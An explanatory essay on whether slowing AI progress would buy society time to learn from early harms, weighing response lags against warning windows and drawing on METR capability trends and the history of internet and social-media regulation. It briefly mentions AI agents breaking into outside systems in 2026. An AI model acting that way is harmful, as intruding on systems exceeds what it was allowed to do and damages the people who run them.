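# Would Slower AI Progress Give Society Time to Adapt and Learn from Early Harms?

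## What does it mean for a society to adapt to AI, and why would speed matter?

Societies have usually suffered some damage from new technologies before working out protections. In Britain, road collisions involving pedestrians rose, then fell as speed limits and safety campaigns took effect and pedestrians became more careful. The number of smokers also rose and then fell, though governments took decades to act after people widely understood the harms of smoking. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) doubt that this approach will work as well again. They fear that AI systems could go from causing nuisances to causing disasters before anyone has finished dealing with the nuisances, so they want AI to improve more slowly. Their argument depends on several separate claims, and testing them requires clearly defined terms.

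### Capability, deployment, diffusion and adaptation

A capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding a security hole in a program, whether or not anyone outside the developer can use the system. Deployment is putting a system to use. Internal deployment is use within the company that built it, which may begin months before customers get access. Diffusion is the spread of the technology through people, firms and institutions. It can trail deployment by years because a hospital that can buy a product may still need to reorganize its work around it.

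*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. It uses "diffusion" a little more narrowly than usual, for the point at which a capability becomes available to users. A company that teaches its staff to recognise fraudulent emails is adapting in this sense, but a developer that trains its model to refuse to write them is not, because that changes the capability. The paper compares this to the difference between preparing for a warmer climate and cutting carbon emissions, and it sorts adaptive measures by where they interrupt the path from use to damage.

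A slowdown acts on AI capabilities in the hope of giving society time to adapt, so by this definition it is not itself adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues do not argue for a slowdown. They call for adaptation because they expect control over capabilities to weaken as costs fall. Training GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI built in 2020, took an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. They also cite an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models, each using more computing power than GPT-3. They allow that limits on the most advanced systems may stay workable for longer than limits on any fixed level of ability. But a slowdown at the frontier would only delay new capabilities. Existing ones would keep getting cheaper, and society would still have to adapt to them.

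### How soon, and how fast

Debates about AI often conflate when very powerful systems will arrive with how fast systems improve before then. Suppose the first system able to do irreversible harm is fifteen years away. Progress could stall for thirteen years and then happen entirely in the last two, or it could be steady throughout. The arrival date is the same, but steady progress gives people far more chance to learn from early harms because it lengthens the warning window, the time between systems able to cause a noticeable harm of some kind and systems able to cause an irreversible one.

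A delay lengthens that window if it falls inside it, but not necessarily if it comes earlier. If developers stopped for five years before any system could do noticeable harm of the relevant kind, then resumed at the old pace, the dangerous system would arrive five years later but the window would be no longer. The added years would help only those willing to prepare on forecasts alone, as two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, did when they funded work on hardening infrastructure in anticipation of AI tools that find software flaws. Because AI has already caused some kinds of harm and not others, the same pause could fall inside the window for one danger and before it for another.

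Speed could also matter for reasons unrelated to learning. A newsletter from The Bulwark, an American opinion site, borrows from ecology the idea that complex systems absorb slow change but break under sudden shocks. The writer expects that if AI displaced many office workers over twenty years, new industries would form and the economy would settle. Over five or ten years, however, each firm's sensible decision to save on wages could leave other firms with fewer customers, until falling demand outweighed the productivity gains. The newsletter offers only an analogy, with no estimate of where the breaking point lies. Its argument also concerns diffusion more than capability, since the shock depends on how fast employers adopt AI. Bernardi and colleagues similarly worry that a large disruption to jobs could cause social instability that is much harder to repair than the early stages of automation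 would have been.

### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the case for slower progress runs as follows.

1. Early AI systems do limited harm, from which people can recover. Everything later depends on this. Would AI give a clear warning before a catastrophe, or would the worst dangers first show themselves when it is too late?
2. People notice the harm and trace it to AI. Bernardi and colleagues point out that AI's part in a harm is often far more indirect and diffuse than that of cigarettes or carbon dioxide. The test here is how quickly societies have acted on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), on companion chatbots and on AI in schools.
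3. People are able to respond, which takes authority and motive as well as knowledge. The history of technological accidents bears on this, because some of them changed the rules within a year while others took decades.
4. The response takes time, and calendar time in particular. How long it takes depends on the steps between a first harm and a working safeguard, and the internet and social media supply the closest record. Whether the calendar is what counts, or how widely people use AI, is a separate question.
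5. The same response would protect against later and more capable systems. What changed after AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026 gives a recent case to examine.
6. So slower growth in capabilities leaves more protection in place when the stakes rise. This conclusion needs three further things: that slow adoption does not already give society enough time, that slower development could buy an amount of time worth having, and that institutions would use it.

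The fifth of these is the easiest to accept without examining it. A speed limit protects pedestrians from next year's cars as well as this year's, but a filter that catches clumsy fraudulent emails may miss fluent ones. Measures that create a standing ability to act, such as a duty to report incidents or an inspector with legal powers, seem more likely to carry over to new systems than measures aimed at one product's faults, but they also take the longest to set up.

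A simple calculation shows a difficulty with the fourth premise. The response lag is the time from the first documented harm to a safeguard that works in practice, and the safeguard comes in time if this lag is shorter than the warning window. In an invented example, if the window would last four years at the present pace of progress and the lag is six years, the safeguard arrives two years late. At half the pace, the window grows to eight years, and a safeguard with the same lag arrives two years before it closes.

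That result assumes that the lag stays at six years, and it may not. Legislators who move only after they have seen a more capable system do something worse will wait twice as long if systems improve at half the speed. Write *w* for the window at the present pace, *f* for the part of the lag that runs on the calendar, and *g* for the part that stretches along with progress. A slowdown by a factor of *S* then gives a safeguard in time only if

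*wS* > *f* + *gS*, which (when *w* is larger than *g*) means *S* > *f* / (*w* − *g*).

Suppose the window is four years at the present speed of progress. If the lag consists of four calendar years, which stay fixed, and two stretching years, which lengthen as progress slows, then progress has to slow to less than half its present speed for the response to fit in the window. If the lag is two calendar years and four stretching ones, no slowdown is enough, because it lengthens the response as much as the window. Someone who believes in slowing AI down and someone who thinks it pointless may therefore agree about every harm so far and disagree only about how much of the lag stretches (*g*).

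### Why speed matters to arguments about catastrophe

Many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe multiply the chances of several steps: that someone builds a system able to do enormous damage, that its safeguards are faulty, that people use it anyway, and that nobody contains it in time. Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Fast progress can raise several of these chances at once, since developers have less time to test, rivals give them reasons to release early, and existing defences were built when systems were weaker. Because the chances multiply, a modest change in each can change the total a lot. If each of the four steps had a 20% chance under slow progress and a 50% chance under fast progress (figures chosen only for illustration), the total would be 0.16% in the slow case and 6.25% in the fast one, about 39 times as much. A forecaster who thought the two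 paces equally likely should average these totals, which gives 3.2%. Raising the average chance of 35% to the fourth power would give only 1.5%, because it ignores that the pace of progress shifts all four chances in the same direction. Slower progress at the frontier can also increase one of the risks, by leaving more time for a dangerous capability to become cheap and reach people who would misuse it. A slowdown therefore lowers the total only if its effect on the other steps outweighs this increase.

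### Older versions of the worry

Briggle and Mitcham, in *Cultural Lag*, trace the first systematic account of the problem to the sociologist William Fielding Ogburn, who argued in 1922 that machines and materials tend to change first, while the laws and customs suited to them follow late. His main test was compensation for injured workers in the United States. He estimated that factories and railways had made accidents common enough to justify compensation laws some time between 1850 and 1870. No state had a general law in force before 1910, and then 42 of the 48 adopted one within about a decade, so he put the lag at about half a century. The remedy was already known, since Germany had had such a scheme since 1884. Ogburn attributed the delay to obstacles such as legislatures that met only every two years, and to the fact that one class needed the change while the whole society had to make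 it. His half-century figure is uncertain because he had to judge when the laws ought to have come, partly by projecting accident rates from 1913 back to 1870. Critics attacked the whole concept as subjective, according to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, and Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, rejects the hypothesis outright, citing problems of causal explanation and selective bias, among other faults. The case itself is harder to dismiss, because American law took decades to change even though the harm was in plain view and a remedy was in use abroad.

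In 1980, David Collingridge argued that while a technology is young and easy to change, people know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. Once the effects are apparent, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The full sentence, printed in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, adds that control is "not rarely impossible", though that paper disputes that this is a true dilemma. A later restatement, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, blames the groups that gather around a technology and come to have an interest in its continuing. Slower AI progress might give people more time in which they know something about the harms and can still act. But technologies become entrenched through use, and firms can go on building their work around today's systems while the next ones are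 delayed. Genus and Stirling do not list slowing down among the remedies in Collingridge's book. He wanted societies to keep several options open, manage entrenchment and choose technologies whose errors they could correct cheaply.

Lawyers call their version the pacing problem. (This is separate from proposals for "pacing" AI, which would deliberately limit how fast frontier capabilities advance without stopping development.) They argue that technologies develop faster and faster while legislatures deadlock, regulators find it harder to revise their own rules, and courts take years. As a result, some risks fall under rules written for an older technology, and others under no rules at all. In 2008, for example, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator in Europe, asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop its start-up because they feared it might destroy the Earth.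 The court refused an interim order, and a spokesperson said that a decision on the merits could take several years. Lawyers tend to propose new legal tools that work faster, which would shorten the response lag without slowing the technology. If the lag were cut to three years, for example, it would fit within a four-year window.

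## What steps lie between a first harm and a working safeguard?

A response lag, whether three years or Ogburn's fifty, covers a series of steps that take different amounts of time. For injured American workers, much of the delay came from getting legislatures to act. With other harms, the delay comes much earlier, because nobody has worked out the cause. A measure that speeds up one step may do nothing to shorten the step causing the delay.

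Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in three stages. A society identifies and assesses risks, finds and assesses possible responses, then carries out the best of them and measures the results. The results lead back to the first stage, since any safeguard leaves some risk in place. Either a harm or a forecast can start the cycle. For a society that learns from early harms, dividing the stages into six steps is useful: people detect the harm, trace its cause, accept that it is a problem, choose a response, put it into practice and enforce it.

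### From detection to enforcement

Detection is quick when victims know what happened and have somewhere to report it. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent email usually finds out, though perhaps not that AI wrote it. Other harms have no obvious starting point. Bernardi and colleagues describe institutions that hand more and more important decisions to AI because each handover looks efficient, until people can no longer supervise the decisions effectively. Funding incident reporting and outside testing can speed up detection. Governments could also collect information before any harm occurs, such as records of large training runs or tests for dangerous capabilities. But outsiders need access as well as money. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes an 11-week study at the AI company Anthropic, in which four researchers from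 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from their report, saying that it was proprietary and could have helped competitors.

Tracing a harm to AI requires records that connect the two. If AI-generated images carry watermarks, or logs show what an AI agent did, investigators can search for the connection, and AI tools can do much of the searching. Other evidence takes time to gather. To find out whether chatbots make teenagers lonelier over several years, researchers have to follow teenagers for several years. More funding would let them follow more teenagers, but the study would take just as long.

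People who agree on the cause may still disagree about whether to act. Bernardi and colleagues think that government, companies, universities, non-profits and often the general public all need to understand a response before it can succeed. Urgency probably does the most to speed agreement, because a shocking event can end a years-long argument. Money can speed or slow agreement. For example, firms that profit from a product can pay for campaigns against restricting it. AI tools could summarise the evidence for a busy legislator, but they offer less help when the two sides understand the evidence and want different things.

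Choosing a response is easy if a good one already exists. Otherwise someone has to invent one, as engineers invented airbags for car crashes, and then test it. Money and AI tools seem most useful at this stage. AI can already help find security holes and suggest repairs, and it can draft several versions of a rule in an afternoon. But a trial of a new rule still has to last long enough for its effects to show.

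Putting a response into practice can be as simple as installing an update, or it can require thousands of employers to find out which AI systems they use, train their staff and renegotiate contracts. Bernardi and colleagues point to shortages of technical skill, funds and organisational capacity, and to a lack of institutions that can get everyone to act when each would rather leave the effort to others. Working across borders makes this harder. When they wrote in 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had not received access to frontier models before their release. People partly attributed this to the difficulty of coordinating with such institutes in several countries. Urgency can make a task a higher priority, but a rushed deadline can also lead organisations to comply only on paper.

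Enforcement may be the slowest step when it depends on the courts. A threat of punishment deters people only if they believe it, and they are more likely to believe it after an authority has punished someone. First, somebody has to break the rule, and the authority has to notice, investigate and win its case, perhaps on appeal. More inspectors and better monitoring software shorten the investigation, but a fair hearing still takes time because the accused need a chance to prepare a defence.

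Some of these steps can overlap. Engineers can work on a filter while investigators trace the source of an attack, and officials can draft a law before the public demands one. When steps must happen in order, the slow ones limit how much time faster tools can save. Suppose a three-year lag consists of one year of searching records, designing measures and drafting rules, and two years of political agreement, training and court cases. If AI tools did the first kind of work ten times as fast, the lag would fall to 2.1 years, and even instant tools would save only about five more weeks.

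### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi and colleagues trace a harm through five stages: a developer builds a capability, the capability reaches users, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Adaptation acts on the last three. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more costly, defence tries to keep that use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows the initial harm.

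Their example of election manipulation shows how these differ. Someone uses AI to produce fake recordings of a candidate, perhaps tailored to individual voters. The initial harm is that voters come to believe false things about the candidate or about when and where to vote. The wider damage is an election result that differs from what voters wanted and a loss of trust in elections. Trust can suffer even if nobody believes the fakes, because politicians can dismiss genuine evidence against them as fake.

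To avoid election interference, governments could make it a crime, and social media platforms could require people to prove they are human before opening an account. To defend against it, public campaigns could teach voters to be sceptical, cameras and editing software could record where a picture came from, and platforms could label or remove fakes. To remedy it, officials could hold open investigations or, in extreme cases, rerun the election, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done. Bernardi and colleagues offer these as examples of how to search for measures and do not claim that any of them is worth adopting. An awareness campaign, for instance, might make the problem worse if it taught voters to doubt everything.

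The measures also take different amounts of time to put in place. A country whose courts can already annul an election can use that power after the first serious case. A new criminal offence needs a law and then a credible threat of prosecution. A shared record of where pictures come from needs camera makers, software companies and platforms to adopt the same system. Elections add a fixed deadline, because a defence that arrives after the vote can't protect it.

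Remedy therefore gives a society some protection while the other measures are still being developed, but only if the damage can be reversed, as when an election can be repeated. A catastrophe that kills a large part of the population cannot be undone, so avoidance and defence would have to be working before it happened. Even remedies for smaller disasters can need long preparation. For attacks on power grids and other essential systems, Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid, both of which have to be in place before an attack.

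### Fast and slow kinds of adaptation

The table runs roughly from fast to slow, though individual cases vary a great deal.

| Kind of adaptation | Example | What mostly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Technical patch | An email provider updates its filter to catch AI-written fraud | Finding the fault, testing the fix and getting it to users |
| Company policy | A platform asks new users to prove they are human | Agreement among a few managers, and the cost to the business |
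| Professional or everyday norm | Relatives call back to check an urgent request for money | How often people meet the problem, and whether they see others changing |
| Statute | A legislature bans deceptive fake recordings of candidates | The legislative calendar, opposition, and the notice people need before the law applies |
| Court precedent | Judges decide whether a developer must pay for harm its chatbot caused | A suitable case, a claimant who can afford it, and appeals |
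| Infrastructure | A power company replaces control systems that attackers could reach | Money, construction, and equipment that lasts for many years |
| Education | Schools teach pupils how to judge AI-generated material | New courses, teacher training, and the time pupils take to grow up |

Quick measures can be easy to reverse. Mother Jones reports that outside auditors' access to AI companies still depends on company policy, while legal requirements are taking shape slowly through state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress. Anthropic has said that it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. It could offer this access, and could withdraw it, without waiting for Congress. A developer can also patch a model that runs on its own servers, but if it has published the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its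 behaviour), other people can keep running the old version.

Several kinds of adaptation together made roads safer. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a post by one of the paper's authors about the same framework, says that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. It credits campaigns, speed limits, crumple zones, seatbelts, airbags and changing attitudes to drink-driving, but does not estimate how much each contributed. The technical changes also took time to spread, since a seatbelt only protects people in cars that have one.

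### How far AI could move during a three-year lag

How much a lag matters depends partly on how much AI improves in the meantime. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR's first dataset, released in March 2025, showed that the horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). Progress has since been faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, gives the new doubling time as about 3.6 months, down from roughly four in the previous version.

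Suppose a safeguard takes three years to arrive and the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. By the time the safeguard works, after nine doublings, AI could complete tasks 512 times as long as when the harm first occurred. If the doubling time were eight months, tasks would be about 23 times as long. Halving the pace reduces the growth factor to its square root, however long the lag. With the newer doubling time of 3.6 months, tasks would be 1,024 times as long after three years at the present pace and 32 times as long at half of it. If a patch took only one month, task length would grow by a factor of about 1.2 in that time.

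Such extrapolation is risky. Ten years of four-month doublings would make tasks about a billion times as long, which is hard to interpret as describing any real system. The pace could also rise. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal index of benchmark results had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the doubling time fell from four months to two halfway through a three-year lag, tasks would grow about 11,600-fold instead of 512-fold.

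The length of a task is also a poor measure of how much harm it could do. Cloning a candidate's voice to mislead voters might take a skilled person a few minutes, while tidying up a company's old software might take weeks and harm nobody. A task that takes ten times as long also isn't necessarily ten times as hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely changed between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

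METR's tasks differ from the situations in which people usually get hurt. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of limitations to point out that a computer can score every task automatically, none involves other autonomous agents, and very few punish mistakes. Someone attacking a power company would face defenders who respond. AI's performance also looks much weaker on real work than on benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports rapid gains on the company's own research work, with success on tasks of two to four hours rising from 23% in March to 46% in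 October. But the rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and gives little information about reliability. That is a good reason to doubt that AI could run a hospital's computers unsupervised, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. If each attempt had a 5% chance of working, and attempts were independent and failures had no consequences for the attacker, a hundred attempts would give a 99.4% chance of at least one success.

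The example still shows how out of date the evidence behind a safeguard may be when the safeguard takes effect. The doubling time matters more for this than the exact horizon, and it seems to be more robust. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the true doubling time could be different, but this possible bias remains untested.

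The calculation also assumes that the response takes three years at either pace. If one of those years instead stretches in proportion as progress slows, the lag at half the pace becomes four years. Task length then doubles six times during the lag, growing 64-fold instead of 23-fold. In the symbols used earlier, with *d* for the doubling time at the present pace, the number of doublings during the lag is *f*/(*dS*) + *g*/*d*. A slowdown shrinks only the first term. The second term is three doublings in this example, so tasks would become more than eight times as long before the safeguard worked, however much AI progress slowed.

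## How long did societies take to adapt to the internet and to social media?

Legislators have sometimes responded to a new online harm within two or three years, as the US Congress did on children's data and Germany did on hate speech, but safeguards that worked in practice took much longer. The table below gives dates for the same steps for each problem. The adoption dates come from Pew Research Center surveys, and the choice of first harm in several rows is a matter of judgement.

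| Problem | Half of US adults using the technology | First documented harm | First norm or technical fix | First binding rule | First enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (US) | Internet, 2000 | 1978, mass advertisement on ARPANET, the internet's forerunner | 1997, shared blocklist of spam sources | Nevada, 1997; CAN-SPAM Act, December 2003 | April 2004 |
| Children's data (US) | Internet, 2000 | 1996, report on marketing websites | 1997, voluntary advertising guidelines | COPPA, October 1998, in force April 2000 | April 2001, first fines |
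| Password fraud, or phishing (US) | Internet, 2000 | About 1995, thefts from AOL customers | 1990s, AOL's warnings never to share a password | Older fraud laws; California's phishing law, 2005 | July 2003, under older law |
| Unencrypted web traffic | Internet, 2000 | 1994, mass capture of passwords | 1995, encryption in Netscape's browser | 2015, US federal websites only | 2018, Chrome marks other sites "not secure" |
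| Misuse of personal data (EU) | Social media, 2011 | 2007, Facebook's Beacon advertising | 2007, an opt-out | 1995 directive; GDPR, applied from May 2018 | January 2019, first large GDPR fine (Google) |
| Illegal posts (EU) | Social media, 2011 | 2015, hate speech about refugees | 2016, voluntary code | Germany, 2017; Digital Services Act, October 2022 | December 2025, first fine under the EU Act (X) |
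| Harm to children (UK) | Social media, 2011 | 2017, death of Molly Russell | 2019, Instagram bans graphic self-harm images | Online Safety Act, October 2023 | October 2025, first fine (4chan) |
| Harm to children (Australia) | Social media, 2011 | 2011, parliamentary report on cyberbullying | 2013, voluntary complaints scheme | Cyberbullying law, 2015; minimum age of 16, in force December 2025 | Minimum age: court case in preparation |
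| Harm to children (US) | Social media, 2011 | 2006, death of Megan Meier | 2008, agreements with 49 states | Missouri's harassment law, 2008 | 2026, verdicts under older laws |

### Spam, children's data, fraud and encryption

In May 1978 a marketer at the computer maker DEC sent an advertisement to about 400 ARPANET users. Recipients complained, and spam stayed rare until the public came online in the 1990s. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 bans false headers but lets senders email anyone until that person asks them to stop. It overrode stricter state laws, including a California law that would have required prior consent. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, brought its first cases under the Act four months after it took effect, yet spam kept growing for years.

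Engineers probably did more to reduce the harm from spam. Mail providers built better filters. In November 2008, two internet carriers cut off McColo, a California hosting company, and worldwide spam fell by roughly two-thirds almost overnight, though it recovered within months. The security firm Kaspersky still counted nearly half of all email as spam in 2024. Most people see little of it, so the harm has fallen even though sending spam is as easy as ever.

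The Center for Media Education, a campaign group, reported in 1996 that websites were using games and cartoon characters to get personal details from children. Two years later the FTC told Congress that 89% of the children's sites it surveyed collected personal information, while fewer than 10% gave parents any control. Congress acted quickly, passing the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) that October. The law requires sites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13. Many companies responded by banning under-13s and asking users for a date of birth, which a child can make up. In 2019, two decades after the law passed, Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle claims that YouTube, one of the largest services, had collected data from viewers of children's channels without consent.

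Societies are still adapting to online fraud. Prosecutors could charge phishing under existing laws, but criminals changed their methods each time banks blocked one. EU rules have required a second proof of identity for most online payments since September 2019, and British payment firms have had to reimburse most people tricked into making a bank transfer since October 2024. The FBI's internet complaint centre recorded losses of $16.6 billion in 2024, compared with $17.8 million in the cases its predecessor referred to police in 2001. Part of the increase is because more people are online and more of them report fraud.

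Web encryption became available early but took more than two decades to spread widely. CERT, an American computer emergency team, warned in February 1994 that intruders had captured passwords for tens of thousands of systems by monitoring network traffic. Within about a year, Netscape's browser could encrypt a connection. But in late 2015 only around 40% of the pages that Firefox users loaded were encrypted, because website owners had to buy certificates, install them by hand and renew them, and rarely faced consequences for not having them. Then Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, began issuing free certificates automatically, and Google's Chrome browser began warning users about sites without them. By 2020 the share was above 80%. Free certificates and pressure from browsers raised it more in five years than it had risen in the previous twenty. New evidence of harm had little to do with the increase,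 apart from the 2013 disclosures about government surveillance.

### Social media before the courts caught up

Congress passed Section 230, the American rule that shaped social media, in February 1996, eight years before Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004. The rule prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in September 2006. A month later Megan Meier, a 13-year-old in Missouri, died by suicide after a neighbour helped torment her through a fake profile on MySpace, which was then larger than Facebook. Missouri tightened its harassment law in 2008. That year MySpace, and then Facebook, signed agreements with the attorneys general of 49 states. MySpace promised to look for ways to verify ages, and Facebook promised to make it harder for adults to find and contact children.

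European governments instead wrote new laws, which took years. The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in January 2012, and it applied from May 2018. It allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, but most cases are led by the regulator in the country where the company has its main EU base. For Meta, Facebook's parent company, that is Ireland. The Irish regulator fined Meta €405 million over children's data on Instagram in September 2022, two years after opening its inquiry.

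The EU's Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create, was proposed in December 2020 and became binding on the biggest platforms in August 2023, nearly three years later. The first fine, €120 million against X, came more than two years after that. Britain published its plan for online safety in April 2019, and duties to protect children took effect in July 2025, a little over six years later. These periods exclude the time before each plan was published.

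Most of that time was spent on consultation, parliamentary stages, guidance and notice periods, which take the same time however fast engineers work. By the earlier formula, fitting six years of such steps into a four-year window would require AI progress to slow to two-thirds of its present speed. If the response also included two years of work that takes proportionally longer as progress slows, progress would have to slow to one-third of its present speed. Neither figure includes the years between the first harms and the published plan.

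### The American trials of 2026

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing or running their services and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said she had used YouTube from the age of six and Instagram from nine. WPXI's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* explains that Section 230 required jurors to ignore the content of posts and videos, so her lawyers focused on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. They had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her depression and anxiety, not the sole cause. Meta's share was $4.2 million, about eleven minutes of its 2025 revenue, which the Los Angeles Times' *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (2026) reports as $200.97 billion. Both companies have appealed.

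New Mexico went further against Meta. A jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for misleading the public about safety, and in August Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million for creating a public nuisance. He also limited teenagers to 90 hours a month on its apps. But KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that he repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment, which protects free speech, as reasons he could not order changes to the algorithm, endless scrolling or autoplay. He held that COPPA, a safeguard from 1998, also prevented him from ordering stricter age checks for young children. Meta said it would appeal this ruling as well.

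The largest result was a settlement later in August, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland. Meta agreed to pay nearly all the states up to $18 billion, with roughly $12 billion guaranteed over ten years and the rest depending largely on rival platforms accepting similar terms. The deal still needed a judge's approval when it was announced. It would limit under-18s to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and block most features for them between midnight and 6 am. Anadolu's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?* notes that Meta admitted no wrongdoing and keeps its personalised recommendations, though teenagers can choose a chronological feed. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director and a witness in the trial, praised the age checks because they come with outside audits and numerical goals. In The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff*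 (2026), he objected that the agreement lets Meta define harm, and compared the time limit to a daily ration of cigarettes.

No second jury has ruled on any of the individual claims, of which more than 3,000 were pending in August. The next plaintiffs settled or withdrew, and Snap, the last defendant in the second Los Angeles trial, settled on 2 November. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) points out that settling spares executives from testifying and keeps internal documents private. Settlements therefore get plaintiffs money sooner but leave the public with less information about what the companies knew.

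### First results of Australia's minimum age

Australia moved fastest once it had decided to set a minimum age for social media accounts. Parliament passed the law about a week after receiving the bill in November 2024 and gave companies a year to prepare. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. In January 2026 the government announced that companies had deactivated, removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

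Surveys of children were less encouraging. The online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents before the law took effect and again three months afterwards. Given's *More than 80% of kids still using social media despite ban* reports that the share with an account fell from about 52% to 42%, while the share using at least one restricted platform fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. More than half said no platform had asked them to confirm their age, and more parents than before were unaware that their child used social media. A University of Newcastle study of 408 adolescents, described in Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), found that over 85% of under-16s still used restricted platforms after three months. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16, so the law may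 have held back some growth, but the sample is too small to give much evidence of this.

Three months is a short test, and we can learn little from weak age checks about what strong ones would do. The government has since doubled the maximum fine to A$109.2 million. In October the regulator was preparing a case against five platforms, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*. In November the country's highest court began hearing two constitutional challenges to the law.

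### Why two decades did not settle the science

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media transformed childhood between 2010 and 2015 and are a major cause of the rise in teenage depression. In US national surveys, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 reporting a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12% in 2010 to about 23% in 2019. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed the book in *Nature* and rejected its causal claim. She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and had mostly found no effects, small effects or mixed results. Where studies did find a link, the reason often seemed to be that teenagers who were already struggling used social media more or differently.

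Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a small effect. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents in Britain and the United States in thousands of defensible ways. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Jean Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) reanalysed some of the same data, looking at girls and boys separately and separating social media from activities such as watching television. Haidt puts the correlation between heavy social media use and poor mental health among girls at roughly 0.15 to 0.20.

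An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose half of all girls are heavy users and 15% of girls are depressed. With a correlation of 0.06, about 17% of heavy users and 13% of the others would be depressed. With a correlation of 0.2, the figures would be 22% and 8%, nearly three times the risk, although heavy use would still explain only 4% of the variation. If heavy use caused the whole gap, it would account for about a seventh of the girls' depression in the first case and almost half in the second. Surveys taken at one moment cannot show whether heavy use causes any of the gap.

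Studies with better designs have found modest effects. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) used Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006 to measure its effect on students. Its arrival worsened an index of their mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect the researchers cite for losing a job. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid a randomly chosen group from about 2,700 American Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks, which raised the group's well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. Christopher Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect of about the same size, 0.088, but could not distinguish it statistically from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that Ferguson had mixed short breaks, which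 can cause withdrawal, with longer ones.

Haidt's better objection is that experiments on individuals could miss a benefit that appears only when a whole group stops. A teenager who leaves Instagram while all her friends stay loses their company and gains little. Orben has helped to plan a trial in Bradford, England, in which whole year groups would reduce their use together. She does not simply hold that social media has no effect. In 2022, she and her colleagues found in British data covering 17,409 people aged 10 to 21 that heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15, a pattern hidden by the average over all ages.

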